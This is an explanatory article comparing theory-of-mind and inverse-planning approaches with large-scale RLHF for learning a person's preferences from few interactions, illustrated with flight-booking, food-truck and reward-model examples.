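# Learning What a Person Wants from Few Interactions: Models of the Mind versus Large-Scale Preference Data

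## What is being learned and how the data are counted

Preference learning is the study of how a machine can work out what a person wants from what they choose, say or correct. The problem arises wherever software acts for somebody without complete instructions, as recommendation systems, household robots and chatbots do. It is hardest with a new user, before the system has observed anything about them, which researchers call a cold start.

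An assistant books flights for a stranger. It offers a $100 flight with two stops that takes more than ten hours, a direct $750 flight that takes under four and a half, and one in between at $370. The stranger takes the $750 flight. Perhaps they dislike changing planes, are in a hurry, or have an employer who pays. The assistant has to book the next trip without knowing why. How much can it learn about the stranger from a handful of such choices, and what does it need to know about people beforehand to learn that fast?

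### Preferences, choices and updating

Researchers write a preference as a function that gives every outcome a score, with higher scores for outcomes the person wants more. Machine-learning researchers call it a reward function and economists call it a utility function; the two terms mean the same thing here. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), which introduced the flight-booking task, the function is a list of weights on features such as price and carrier. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reduced the task to four features (departure time, duration, number of stops and price) and allowed each weight one of five values: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights. There are 625 combinations of weights, and excluding the one where every weight is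 zero leaves 624 possible travellers.

A flight's score is the sum of its feature values, each multiplied by its weight. For example, a traveller might have weights of −1 on price, −0.5 on duration and 0 on the other features, with price and duration both on a scale from 0 to 1. A slow, cheap flight (price 0.2, duration 0.8) scores −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6. A faster, more expensive one (price 0.7, duration 0.2) scores −0.7 − 0.1 = −0.8. The traveller prefers the slow flight because its score is 0.2 higher.

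Liking an option better does not guarantee choosing it, since people misread departure times and lose concentration. A choice model therefore gives the probability of each choice for a given preference. The standard one is the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × utility)

Dividing each term by the sum of the terms for all the options gives the probability that the person chooses that option. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the probability of taking the best option approaches 1. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) use the same flight task in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. They point out that, for a given β, the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on the difference in their utilities,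 so the rule predicts the most mistakes when two options are nearly equal. The traveller above, whose options differ in utility by 0.2, takes the slow flight 55% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 10. Statisticians call the two-option case the Bradley–Terry model, after Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the softmax rule from the modest assumption that a person's average reward falls short of the best possible by no more than some margin. Many patterns of choice satisfy this assumption. The softmax is the one with the highest entropy, which in the technical sense means that it adds no further assumptions. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) acknowledges that the rule is convenient but points to alternatives, such as random-utility models, in which a person always chooses the option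 with the highest utility but the utilities fluctuate at random.

A system with a choice model can use Bayes' rule to infer a person's preferences from their choices. It starts with a prior, the probability it gives each candidate preference before observing the person. For each candidate, the choice model gives the likelihood, the probability that someone with that preference would have made the observed choice. The system multiplies each candidate's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This gives the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next choice.

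A toy example shows how much the starting probability matters. Suppose every traveller is either a bargain hunter or in a hurry, each kind gets 0.5 more utility from its preferred flight, cheap or fast, and β is 4. Each purchase of the fast flight then multiplies the odds of "in a hurry" by about 7.4. From even odds, one purchase raises the probability to 88%. From a prior of one in ten, one purchase raises it to only 45%, and a second to 86%. The value of β matters just as much. If the system had assumed a β of 20, one purchase would have multiplied the odds by about 22,000, and a bargain hunter who clicked on the fast flight by mistake would have been classified as in a hurry with near certainty. This fits the finding in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) that overestimating β is particularly harmful.

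Large language models can behave as if they had lopsided priors. These models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and then usually tuned to follow instructions. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that, without specific training, they often respond as if everyone wants the cheapest option, much as they would with a prior that put most of its probability on bargain hunters.

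### Where the choice model comes from

People infer one another's preferences using theory of mind, which *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) defines as the capacity to explain, predict and justify behaviour by ascribing goals, intentions, beliefs or desires to others. Computational models of it usually use inverse planning, which *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) describes as Bayesian inference over the goals and beliefs behind an action.

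Inverse reinforcement learning has the narrower aim of recovering a reward function from demonstrations, usually assuming that the demonstrator acts almost optimally. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, calls this assumption fundamental to the method but adds that people demonstrating a task to a robot rarely satisfy it. Steering a robot by remote control is difficult, so a clumsy movement may not reflect what the person wants.

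In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a system's outputs by comparing them, and a neural network called the reward model learns to score outputs in agreement with those comparisons. Further training then pushes the system towards outputs that score highly. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that judgements are much easier to give than demonstrations and do not require the judge to perform the task well. RLHF still needs a choice model, generally the softmax. Standard versions treat β as one fixed number for the overall noise in the feedback, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). They also fit one reward function to everybody's judgements together. If one reader prefers a formal answer and another a casual one, the model scores the two answers about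 equally, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) explains.

### How much a choice can reveal

Whatever the method, simple arithmetic limits what it can extract from a few choices. A person choosing among k options can give k different answers, so one choice carries at most log₂(k) bits of information: one bit for a pair, about 1.58 bits for three options. After n choices there are at most kⁿ possible records. Two candidate preferences that produce the same record remain indistinguishable, so telling N candidates apart requires kⁿ to be at least N, which means

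n ≥ log(N) / log(k)

A person must make at least ten two-way comparisons to distinguish 1,000 candidates, because log(1,000)/log(2) is 9.97. With three options at a time, log(1,000)/log(3) is 6.29, so the minimum is seven. These minimums hold even when each question depends on the earlier answers, and mistakes by the person can only raise them.

How much an answer can reveal depends on its form. Bıyık contrasts a comparison, which gives a single verdict on two whole robot movements, with a demonstration, which reveals an action at every time step. A sentence can also carry more information than a choice between two or three options, because it can take far more forms.

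In the flight task, telling all 624 travellers apart takes at least six three-way choices. Qiu and colleagues gave their assistants five, which can produce at most 243 different records, so no method could have identified every traveller exactly. As a benchmark, they ran the exact Bayesian calculation, which started with all 624 candidates equally likely, ruled out those that contradicted the traveller's choices, and recommended flights using the average weights of the remaining candidates. It correctly predicted 58% of the traveller's choices among new sets of three flights after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

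An assistant can therefore predict choices well without fully identifying a traveller's preferences. Two travellers who differ by half a step in how much they mind a late departure will pick the same flight from many sets of three, so an assistant that confuses them loses little accuracy. The limit does not account for all the remaining errors. Qiu and colleagues drew their flights at random, so a set may contain one flight that nearly every surviving candidate would choose, and the traveller's answer then adds almost no information.

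Knowing in advance which preferences are possible lowers the limit, sometimes greatly. A complete ranking of 100 flights could take any of 100! orders (100 × 99 × 98 and so on), and identifying one takes at least 525 two-way comparisons. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) observes that any other way of communicating the ranking needs as many bits in the worst case. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) studies the case where the options have known positions in d-dimensional space and the person ranks them by their distance from an ideal point. The number of possible rankings of n options then grows roughly like n²ᵈ, far more slowly than n!. For 100 flights in two dimensions, the paper's formula gives about 12 million possible rankings, which reduces the minimum from 525 comparisons to 24.

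Their example is an optician who finds one prescription among millions by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times. This works because the optician understands how lenses relate to one another and chooses each new pair accordingly. Finding the exact ranking of the 100 flights from randomly drawn pairs would take most of the 4,950 possible comparisons.

A prior also reduces the number of questions needed, by making some candidates unlikely instead of impossible. If ten of the 1,000 candidates account for 90% of the population in equal shares, and the other 990 evenly split the remaining 10%, the minimum average number of two-way questions drops from about ten to about 4.5. A questionnaire tuned to that prior asks three or four questions of a person with one of the ten common preferences and about thirteen of anyone else, compared with about ten without the prior. A system that learns quickly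 on average may therefore be slow with people unlike those it has learned from.

### Three ways of counting data

Whatever a system does not learn from a person's own answers must come from another source, and "data-efficient" can refer to any of three quantities. The first is per-person data, which are the choices, remarks and corrections of the one person the system serves. The second is population data, which are the behaviour or judgements of other people. The third is the effort of building a model of how people decide, whether through psychological experiments or expert labour.

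Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, show how much the first two can differ. They fitted their system to each of 28 volunteers using 15 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers, which give at most 15 bits per volunteer. The language model underlying their scoring network has about half a billion parameters, which 15 bits cannot set. But the network was already trained on text, and it had then learned a small set of base scoring functions from 8,400 judgements, 100 from each of 84 users simulated by a language model. The volunteers' answers only had to determine how much weight each base function should get. Training a separate model for every user typically takes thousands of judgements from each.

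By contrast, Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that standard RLHF needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples from the population. It needs none from a new user, so it scores responses for that user the same way as for everyone else.

The Bayesian benchmark in the flight task appears to need less data than either, with five choices from the traveller and none from anybody else, but Qiu and colleagues had also given it the four features that matter, the five permitted weights and the fact that these travellers never make mistakes. This information was correct because they had also built the travellers. They acknowledge that real people do not always choose what maximises their utility and may change their preferences over time. For an actual traveller, somebody would first have to find out which features matter, which takes either research or population data. The 81% is best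 read as what five choices can achieve when the model of the person is exactly right.

Building an accurate cognitive model can take a lot of work. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, an essay on cognitive models as a route to AI, Tenenbaum (2026) acknowledges that in each domain where such models predict human reasoning well, cognitive scientists have written at least part of the code by hand. Programming a model used to take weeks, though Tenenbaum expects AI coding tools to cut this to a day or less. Another option is to train a model on a large amount of behavioral data. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* presents Centaur, a language model tuned to predict how people behave in psychological experiments. Its training set covers more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices in 160 experiments.

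Expert effort and data can partly substitute for each other. *Data for IRL*, an essay on what inverse reinforcement learning would need to learn human values, considers models that allow for people acting against their own values. It argues that a flexible model of this kind needs more data to avoid overfitting than one with stronger psychological assumptions built in. The essay also notes that people share many values, so what a system has learned about others can serve as a prior for someone new.

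Which quantity to reduce depends on who bears the burden. A developer can spread the cost of a large dataset, or of a good psychological model, over millions of users. But every user has to answer the fifteen questions, and many people will not answer that many to book a flight.

Researchers hold three main positions on where the missing information should come from. Tenenbaum and others who model the mind want to build in an account of how beliefs, goals and reasoning produce behaviour, so that a few actions reveal much about a person. The researchers behind RLHF collect judgements from very large numbers of people and let a neural network find the regularities in them. In the third approach, taken by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) in *LoRe* and by Shenfeld and colleagues, data from many people are used to learn a small set of shared reward functions, and a few examples from a new person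 are then used to fit only that person's weights on those functions.

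## The case for modelling the person's mind

People often need very little evidence to work out what somebody else wants. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns round and starts running the other way. An onlooker who has never met her can think of reasons why. Perhaps she changed her mind about where to go, or has just posted a letter and is hurrying to her next errand. Baker and colleagues propose that people expect others to choose efficient ways to get what they want, given what they believe. An observer can therefore work backwards from an action to the wants and beliefs that would make it sensible.

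The main argument for building the same ability into machines is that it reduces the data they need. Some earlier programs for recognising plans had to estimate from a large dataset how people with each goal behave. A program built to assume that people act sensibly can calculate this instead, even for a situation nobody has recorded. Given the floor plan of an unfamiliar building, it can work out which way someone would walk to find the exit or the café. Acquiring this assumption may also take little experience. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which infants of six to twelve months expected a moving shape to keep taking the most efficient path to its goal after the obstacles had changed.

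Jara-Ettinger (2019) describes theory of mind as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, and Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) take up this view in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*. But theory of mind also has to account for what the person believes, because someone with a false belief can act sensibly and still walk away from what they want.

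### How inverse planning works

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example. A student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) serve the campus, but there are only two parking spots. From the door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean truck. People who watch an animation of this conclude that he was hoping for Mexican food, although the Mexican truck never appears.

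Inverse planning reaches the same conclusion in four steps. The observer first lists what the student might want and believe. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are three equally likely candidates, one for each truck that could be the student's favourite, and that the student does not know what is in the far spot.

The observer then plans as the student would under each candidate preference. A student who likes Korean food best has no good reason to walk past the Korean truck, so the chance that he does might be 5%. One who prefers either of the other trucks would walk on to look perhaps 90% of the time. Once the Lebanese truck comes into view, the chance of turning back is 95% for a student who likes Korean food best and 5% for one who likes Lebanese food best. A student who wanted Mexican food must settle for his second choice, which the observer does not know, so the chance that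 he turns back is 50%.

The observer then scores each candidate by multiplying the probabilities it gives to the student's actions. Bayes' rule converts these scores into probabilities. If the priors are equal, each candidate's probability is its score divided by the sum of all the scores.

| Favourite truck | Walks past the Korean truck | Turns back on seeing the Lebanese truck | Product | Probability afterwards |
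|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 9% |
| Lebanese | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 8% |
| Mexican | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 83% |

These illustrative numbers show how each action contributes. Walking past the Korean truck leaves the Lebanese and Mexican trucks tied at about 49% each, and turning back breaks the tie. Turning back also suggests what the student likes second best. If the observer splits the third candidate according to the student's second choice, the complete ranking of Mexican, then Korean, then Lebanese gets a probability of 79%. The people who watched the animation ranked the trucks in the same order.

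In the full model the student's beliefs are uncertain as well. Each hypothesis combines a utility for eating at each truck with an initial belief about what is out of sight, and every step of walking has a small cost. A softmax rule allows for occasional bad moves. For a single action, Bayes' rule becomes:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percepts, old belief) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

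From right to left, the terms are the prior, what the student can see from where he stands, how seeing it changes his belief, and how he acts on that belief. The observer can therefore use the same calculation to infer what the student believes. Suppose the observer knows that the student likes Mexican food best, and thinks it equally likely that he expected the Mexican truck, the Lebanese truck or an empty spot. If the student would go and look 90% of the time when expecting the Mexican truck and 10% of the time in each of the other cases, seeing him set off raises the probability that he expected the Mexican truck from 33% to 82%.

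A program that only counts purchases would record one Korean lunch and conclude that the student likes Korean food. Watching him longer might not correct the mistake. If the Mexican truck rarely comes to campus, he will eat Korean food on most days, and the count will mainly reflect which trucks turn up.

The same problem arises in online shopping, where a log of clicks usually leaves out what else was on the page. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* addresses it by having a language model reconstruct the options the shopper could see and then propose several beliefs that would explain the choice. The system writes a profile of the shopper from these beliefs. In tests on Amazon shopping sessions, these profiles did at least as well as profiles drawn from interviews with the same people.

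### Tests against human judgement

If people read one another this way, an inverse-planning model should predict their judgements, including the uncertain ones. In the maze study, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of "aliens" moving towards one of three marked goals, paused each one partway and asked how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When an alien went round the wall instead of through the gap, viewers thought one of the goals was less likely, because an alien heading there would have taken the short cut. The same path round a solid wall did not lower their ratings of that goal.

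The best inverse-planning model, which allowed the alien to change its goal occasionally, had a correlation of 0.97 with the viewers' ratings (1 would be perfect agreement). In a second experiment, 16 people judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point on its path, and the model's correlation with their judgements was 0.95. But a crude rule, that the alien is heading for whatever it last moved towards, had correlations of 0.96 and 0.91 in the two experiments.

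The two made similar predictions for most of the films. The difference came mainly from films in which the latest steps fitted two goals equally well but the earlier path favoured one of them. In some of these, viewers rated the favoured goal nearly twice as likely as the other, while the crude rule gave the two goals about equal ratings. The assumptions about the alien's mind also mattered a great deal. A planning model in which the alien kept a single fixed goal scored 0.82 and 0.57, well below the crude rule.

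The food-truck study gives stronger evidence because it compares the full model with versions that lack one of its parts. Sixteen people watched 73 scenarios and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. The full model's correlation with their ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When the model assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlation fell to 0.72 for desires and there was none for beliefs. When it assumed that walking took no effort, the correlations were 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs.

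Baker and colleagues also tested a rival model that linked the student's movements directly to the ratings, without representing mental states. It matched the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but scored only 0.62 on desires.

The 0.91 comes from 73 scenarios, but these fall into only seven types, and people's ratings of desires hardly varied within a type. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios barely correlated with those ratings.

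A further experiment, with 176 people, tested whether the model would carry over to a new question. Viewers saw only a person's path and had to say where three food carts stood. They knew that he liked cart A best, then B, then C, that he would keep looking until he found the best open cart, and that A or B might be closed. On one path, he sees the north spot, walks on until he can see the west spot, then goes back and eats at the north one. Viewers overwhelmingly placed B in the north, A in the west and C in the east, which is the only arrangement that explains the path. He would have stayed in the north if the open cart there had been A, and he would have checked the east if A could still have been there, so he must have found A closed in the west.

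The inverse-planning model's correlation with the viewers' answers was again 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the rival based on movements. The researchers had to refit the rival with 48 weights instead of the earlier ten, while the inverse-planning model needed a new value for only one number, β. This difference in refitting supports the claim about data more directly than the correlations do, since the rival needed new human ratings for each kind of question.

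All these studies concern people walking somewhere. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) instead studies choices between bundles of goods. If Alice orders the only boxed lunch with an aubergine sandwich, she probably likes aubergine, but if that box is also the only one with a cookie, she may just have wanted the cookie. The paper's model adds up the utilities of the items in each box, uses the softmax rule to turn the totals into choice probabilities, and then uses Bayes' rule to infer her preferences from her choice.

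Some choices reveal more than others about what a person wants. Suppose ordinary sweets are worth 1 unit each, sweet X is worth either 1 or 5 with equal probability, and β is 1. Someone choosing between four ordinary sweets and a single X would pick X 73% of the time if it is worth 5 and 5% of the time if it is worth 1, so seeing them pick X raises the probability that it is worth 5 from 50% to 94%. If they instead pick X and three ordinary sweets over one ordinary sweet, the probability rises only to 51%, because they would almost certainly make that choice whether X is worth 1 or 5.

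Jern and colleagues had participants rank 47 such choices by how strongly each one suggested a liking for X, and their model's predictions agreed with the rankings. Older theories in social psychology offer rules of thumb, such as giving more weight to a feature that none of the rejected options had. These theories do not cover cases where the rules conflict, and the inverse model does not need such rules. In a second experiment, the inverse model also predicted a result that earlier accounts could not explain. A third experiment found that participants did not expect others to always choose the best option, which fits the softmax rule's allowance for mistakes.

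Young children seem to make similar inferences. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) applied nearly the same model to earlier experiments, including one by Kushnir and colleagues with three- and four-year-olds. A squirrel puppet took five red discs from a box of toys, and the child then chose which of three toys Squirrel liked. Over two rounds, children chose the type Squirrel had taken an average of 0.96 times when the box held only that type, 1.29 times when half the toys were that type, and 1.67 times when only 18% were. Guessing would give an average of 0.67. A program that counted choices would give the same result for all three boxes, since Squirrel took five discs from each.

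Lucas and colleagues also propose an explanation for how children learn that tastes differ. In an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik, an adult showed pleasure at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then held out a hand and asked for some food. Broccoli made up 12.5% of the 14-month-olds' offers and 69% of the 18-month-olds'. Most children that age prefer the crackers, and the younger ones offered what they liked themselves. A Bayesian learner with few observations does better to assume that everyone has the same tastes, because this simpler theory explains the data almost as well as one that gives each person separate preferences. The more complex theory becomes the better choice only after enough exceptions have accumulated. Simulations by Lucas and colleagues reproduced the shift, but this does not show that it happens in children for the same reason.

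The human studies measure how well a model agrees with observers, who can be wrong. The aliens and the hungry student were animations, so there were no real wants to check the observers' judgments against. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They suggest that people may well plan efficiently when walking to get food, an ancient kind of problem, and that observers may then assume the same efficiency in decisions that people make badly. In that case the model would correctly describe how people read minds but still mislead an assistant that relied on it. People also have false beliefs and plan poorly, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman point out, so an assistant's inferences depend on how well its model allows for this.

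### Keeping the calculation manageable

The flight task described earlier involves no planning because the traveller just picks one flight, so a computer can score 624 candidates almost instantly. When someone acts over many steps, the program has to solve a planning problem for every candidate, and if the person cannot see everything, each plan must cover whatever they might discover on the way. The number of candidates also grows quickly. If the appeal of each food truck could take one of seven levels, three trucks would give 343 combinations and ten would give about 282 million, not counting the different beliefs the person might hold.

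In the food-truck study, Baker and colleagues used small maps and approximate planning algorithms. They also suggest inferring desires and beliefs in turn, starting with a neutral guess about the beliefs, inferring the desires from the whole path, and then using those desires to revise the beliefs. Another option is to model the person as a bounded planner who looks only a few steps ahead and replans along the way. This takes less computation and is probably closer to how people really plan.

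More recent systems use language models to avoid much of the planning. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot built a structure together from nine pieces, each knowing only how it should look from their own side. The robot had to infer the person's target from what they did. For each possible target, the system asks a language model what someone with that target would plausibly do, instead of computing the best strategy. It then asks how well this matches the person's actual moves, and uses the answer in place of the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

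In a pilot with five graduate students, teams took 5.2 steps on average with this inference and 6.4 without it. The result is encouraging, but the sample was very small and the robot had only four possible targets to choose from.

The same calculation can include what a person says. Mangalindan and colleagues treat each of the person's turns as an action paired with a message, and the likelihood covers both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), whose work Gelpí and colleagues build on, call this kind of approach language-guided inverse planning. Suppose the student mutters "not today, then" as he looks round the corner. If someone hoping for Mexican food would say this 30% of the time and anyone else 1% of the time, the probability that he wants Mexican food rises from 83% to over 99%. A language model can estimate such likelihoods when the person speaks, which avoids the hopeless task of writing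 them down in advance for every possible remark.

Inverse planning needs a set of hypotheses about what the person likes. Gelpí and colleagues built LAIP (LLM-augmented inverse planning), which uses a language model to propose them. For each hypothesis, the model also estimates how likely the person is to take each available action. After the person acts, ordinary code applies Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis.

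The first test adapted a task from *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), replacing its trucks with restaurants that might be closed. A diner passes a Chinese restaurant, goes far enough to see that the Japanese one is closed, and returns to the Chinese one. The right inference is that the diner prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. LAIP gave this hypothesis, one of 20, a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o, the language model LAIP used, gave it 1.2% when asked directly. Two general-purpose methods for improving a model's reasoning, ReAct and Reflexion, became more confident that the diner preferred Chinese food, the same wrong conclusion one would reach by counting purchases. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner turned back anyway, LAIP lowered the probability of the Japanese-first hypothesis to 0.3%.

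In a second test, Gelpí and colleagues compared five ways of dividing the work, using ten routes and up to seven language models. They checked whether each language model's answers had a statistically significant correlation with an exact Bayesian calculation.

| Configuration | What the language model does | Models that tracked the exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Full LAIP | Estimates action probabilities separately for each hypothesis; code applies Bayes' rule | 7 of 7 |
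| LAIP without code for Bayes' rule | Estimates the probabilities separately, then applies Bayes' rule itself | 3 of 7 |
| LAIP in one prompt | Carries out all the steps in a single answer | 2 of 6 |
| Step-by-step prompt | Reasons step by step without LAIP's instructions | 0 of 6 |
| Direct prompt | Gives the probabilities outright | 0 of 6 |

With GPT-4o, full LAIP reached a correlation of 0.94. Moving the arithmetic into code made no difference to GPT-4o but helped some smaller models considerably. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may need less of this help.

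The results were more mixed on MMToM-QA, a set of questions about someone searching for objects in an apartment. LAIP with GPT-4 inferred the person's goal correctly 67.5% of the time, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for humans. It did better than humans when the person had just updated a belief (80.4% against 65.0%). But it did much worse when the person held a false belief (46.6% against 76.7%), even though handling false beliefs is one of the main reasons to model a mind.

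A last example is closer to an assistant's task. Carol wants to book a restaurant for Alice's birthday and has seen Alice, played by a language model, choose food four times. Three of those times, illness, location or availability ruled out the food Alice would have liked. LAIP put 37.1% of its probability on two hypotheses that matched her real tastes, Thai and Indian food. When asked directly, the language model put 4.7% on these and 62.2% on the idea that she likes plain or comforting food. LAIP did better because it discounted the choices that Alice had little say in.

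Knowing why someone did something can also help predict what they want done with unfamiliar objects. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that watches someone pack a paintbrush for an art class. If the robot infers that the person wants to pack art supplies, it can also pack modelling clay and leave out a dish scrubber that merely looks like the brush. Across four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this method did better than methods that matched objects by how similar they looked or how similar their descriptions were.

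Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may propose stereotyped candidates. If a person's real preference is not among the 20 proposed, observing the person for longer will not reveal it.

### When the person is teaching

So far the person has acted without regard for the observer, but someone who wants to be understood acts differently. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook alone in the kitchen works as efficiently as hygiene allows, while a cook with a pupil may wash their hands extra thoroughly after touching the raw meat so that the pupil notices.

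Their model of a teacher adds one layer to inverse planning. The teacher imagines an observer who sees each possible path and infers the reward function behind it, and then favours the paths from which the observer would infer the right one:

P(path shown | reward) ∝ P(observer infers reward | path)^α

The exponent α measures how strongly the teacher favours the most informative path. Suppose two routes to goal X are equally short, so someone who is only trying to get there takes each half the time. Someone heading for goal Y would take the first route 25% of the time and the second 5% of the time. An observer who starts out thinking the two goals are equally likely would give X a probability of 67% after seeing the first route and 91% after seeing the second. A teacher with an α of 5 would therefore take the second route about 83% of the time, although it is no shorter.

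People tend to act more revealingly when they are showing someone a goal than when they are only trying to reach it. In an experiment with 60 online participants, half had to reach a goal on a grid and the other half had to show a partner where it was. For the two goals where the choice of route could make a difference, the participants showing a partner the goal took the more revealing route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the others. They did so even though reaching the goal was enough to reveal its location.

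In a second experiment, also with 60 people, stepping on some colours of tile was safe and stepping on others lost them points. People demonstrating the task walked on several safe colours and crossed back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people just doing the task, and scored about as many points.

Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which treats every path as an attempt to do the task. It recovered the true rewards more accurately from the paths of people who were showing how to do the task. However, the researchers had allowed only the goal tile to have a positive value. Without this restriction, the algorithm might have inferred from the detours over safe tiles that people enjoyed standing on them. An algorithm that treats the paths as teaching can avoid this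 mistake. This is part of the appeal of assistance games, in which the person and the machine share a goal that only the person knows at the start.

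## The case for learning from large datasets of human judgements

A program that watches people walk across coloured tiles has to infer whether they are teaching or just walking. Asking them to compare two results avoids most of the uncertainty. If someone reads two summaries and picks the second, they have said which one they want, and the program can record the answer without a theory of their beliefs or plans. The case for RLHF is that, with enough such answers, a neural network can learn what people want without one.

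### Asking instead of inferring

Some AI safety researchers argue on these grounds that much of inverse reinforcement learning offers little beyond data efficiency. They think it mostly learns from indirect evidence about what people value, and that it reaches predictably worse conclusions about preferences than RLHF does. On this view, developers who can afford to collect enough human comparisons have no reason to accept worse conclusions to save data. These critics allow that inverse reinforcement learning might overcome some real limitations of RLHF, but they think most researchers in the field have not thought carefully about how.

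After watching the student look for lunch, for example, the observer was only 83% sure that he wanted Mexican food. The observer could instead have asked him one question, "Mexican or Korean?"

Kaufmann and colleagues list further problems with learning from demonstrations. There is generally no reliable way to recover a single reward function from them, and a system that learns from a demonstrator struggles to outperform the demonstrator. People also often behave differently from how they want a machine to behave. A driver who speeds may still want a driverless taxi to keep to the limit, and can express that preference directly by comparing two taxi rides.

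The argument is weaker when an assistant meets someone new, because the main difficulty is then learning from little data. The case for large datasets therefore also depends on the claim that what a network learns from many people applies to a new person.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a broader argument from the history of AI. *The Bitter Lesson* reviews 70 years of research and concludes that general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. The chess program that defeated Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, entrants that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical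 methods that did much more computation. Sutton finds that building in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning.

Sutton also applies the lesson to models of the mind. He argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them, including about space, objects or multiple agents. They should build in only the methods that can discover those contents. On this view, the beliefs, desires and walking effort built into the food-truck model work well in a small experiment but later hold the field back.

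The analogy with chess is weak because a chess program only has to win, whether or not it plays like a person. A system that learns preferences has to predict people, so how they think is part of its subject. Speech recognition is a closer comparison because people produce speech, yet systems built on knowledge of how they produce it eventually did worse than systems that learned from large datasets.

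A second difference, harder to dismiss, is that Sutton's lesson relies on computation getting cheaper, and human judgement has not become cheaper in the same way. A Go program can generate its own data by playing against itself, but self-play cannot show which of two letters a person would rather send. Developers have tried to avoid this expense by collecting votes that people had already cast for other reasons, and by having language models do most of the labelling.

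### From comparisons to behaviour

RLHF turns judgements into behaviour in three steps. In the first, a language model writes two answers to the same request, and an annotator picks the better one.

The second step is to fit the scores. Developers usually make the reward model out of a language model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, describe the standard change: they replace the last layer, which would otherwise predict the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry model then converts the scores of two answers, A and B, into a prediction about the annotator:

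P(annotator picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. This is the softmax rule for two options with β set to 1. The network can still represent more reliable judgements by spreading its scores further apart.

Training reduces the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the annotator's choice. If the model scored the chosen answer 1 point above the other, the loss is 0.31. If the model scored the chosen answer 1 point below, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the network more. Averaged over thousands of pairs, these small corrections move the scores towards agreement with the annotators.

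*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that fitting a reward model to human comparisons is logistic regression on differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would change none of the predictions, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. Developers have to test a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons left out of its training data, and by how systems trained with it behave.

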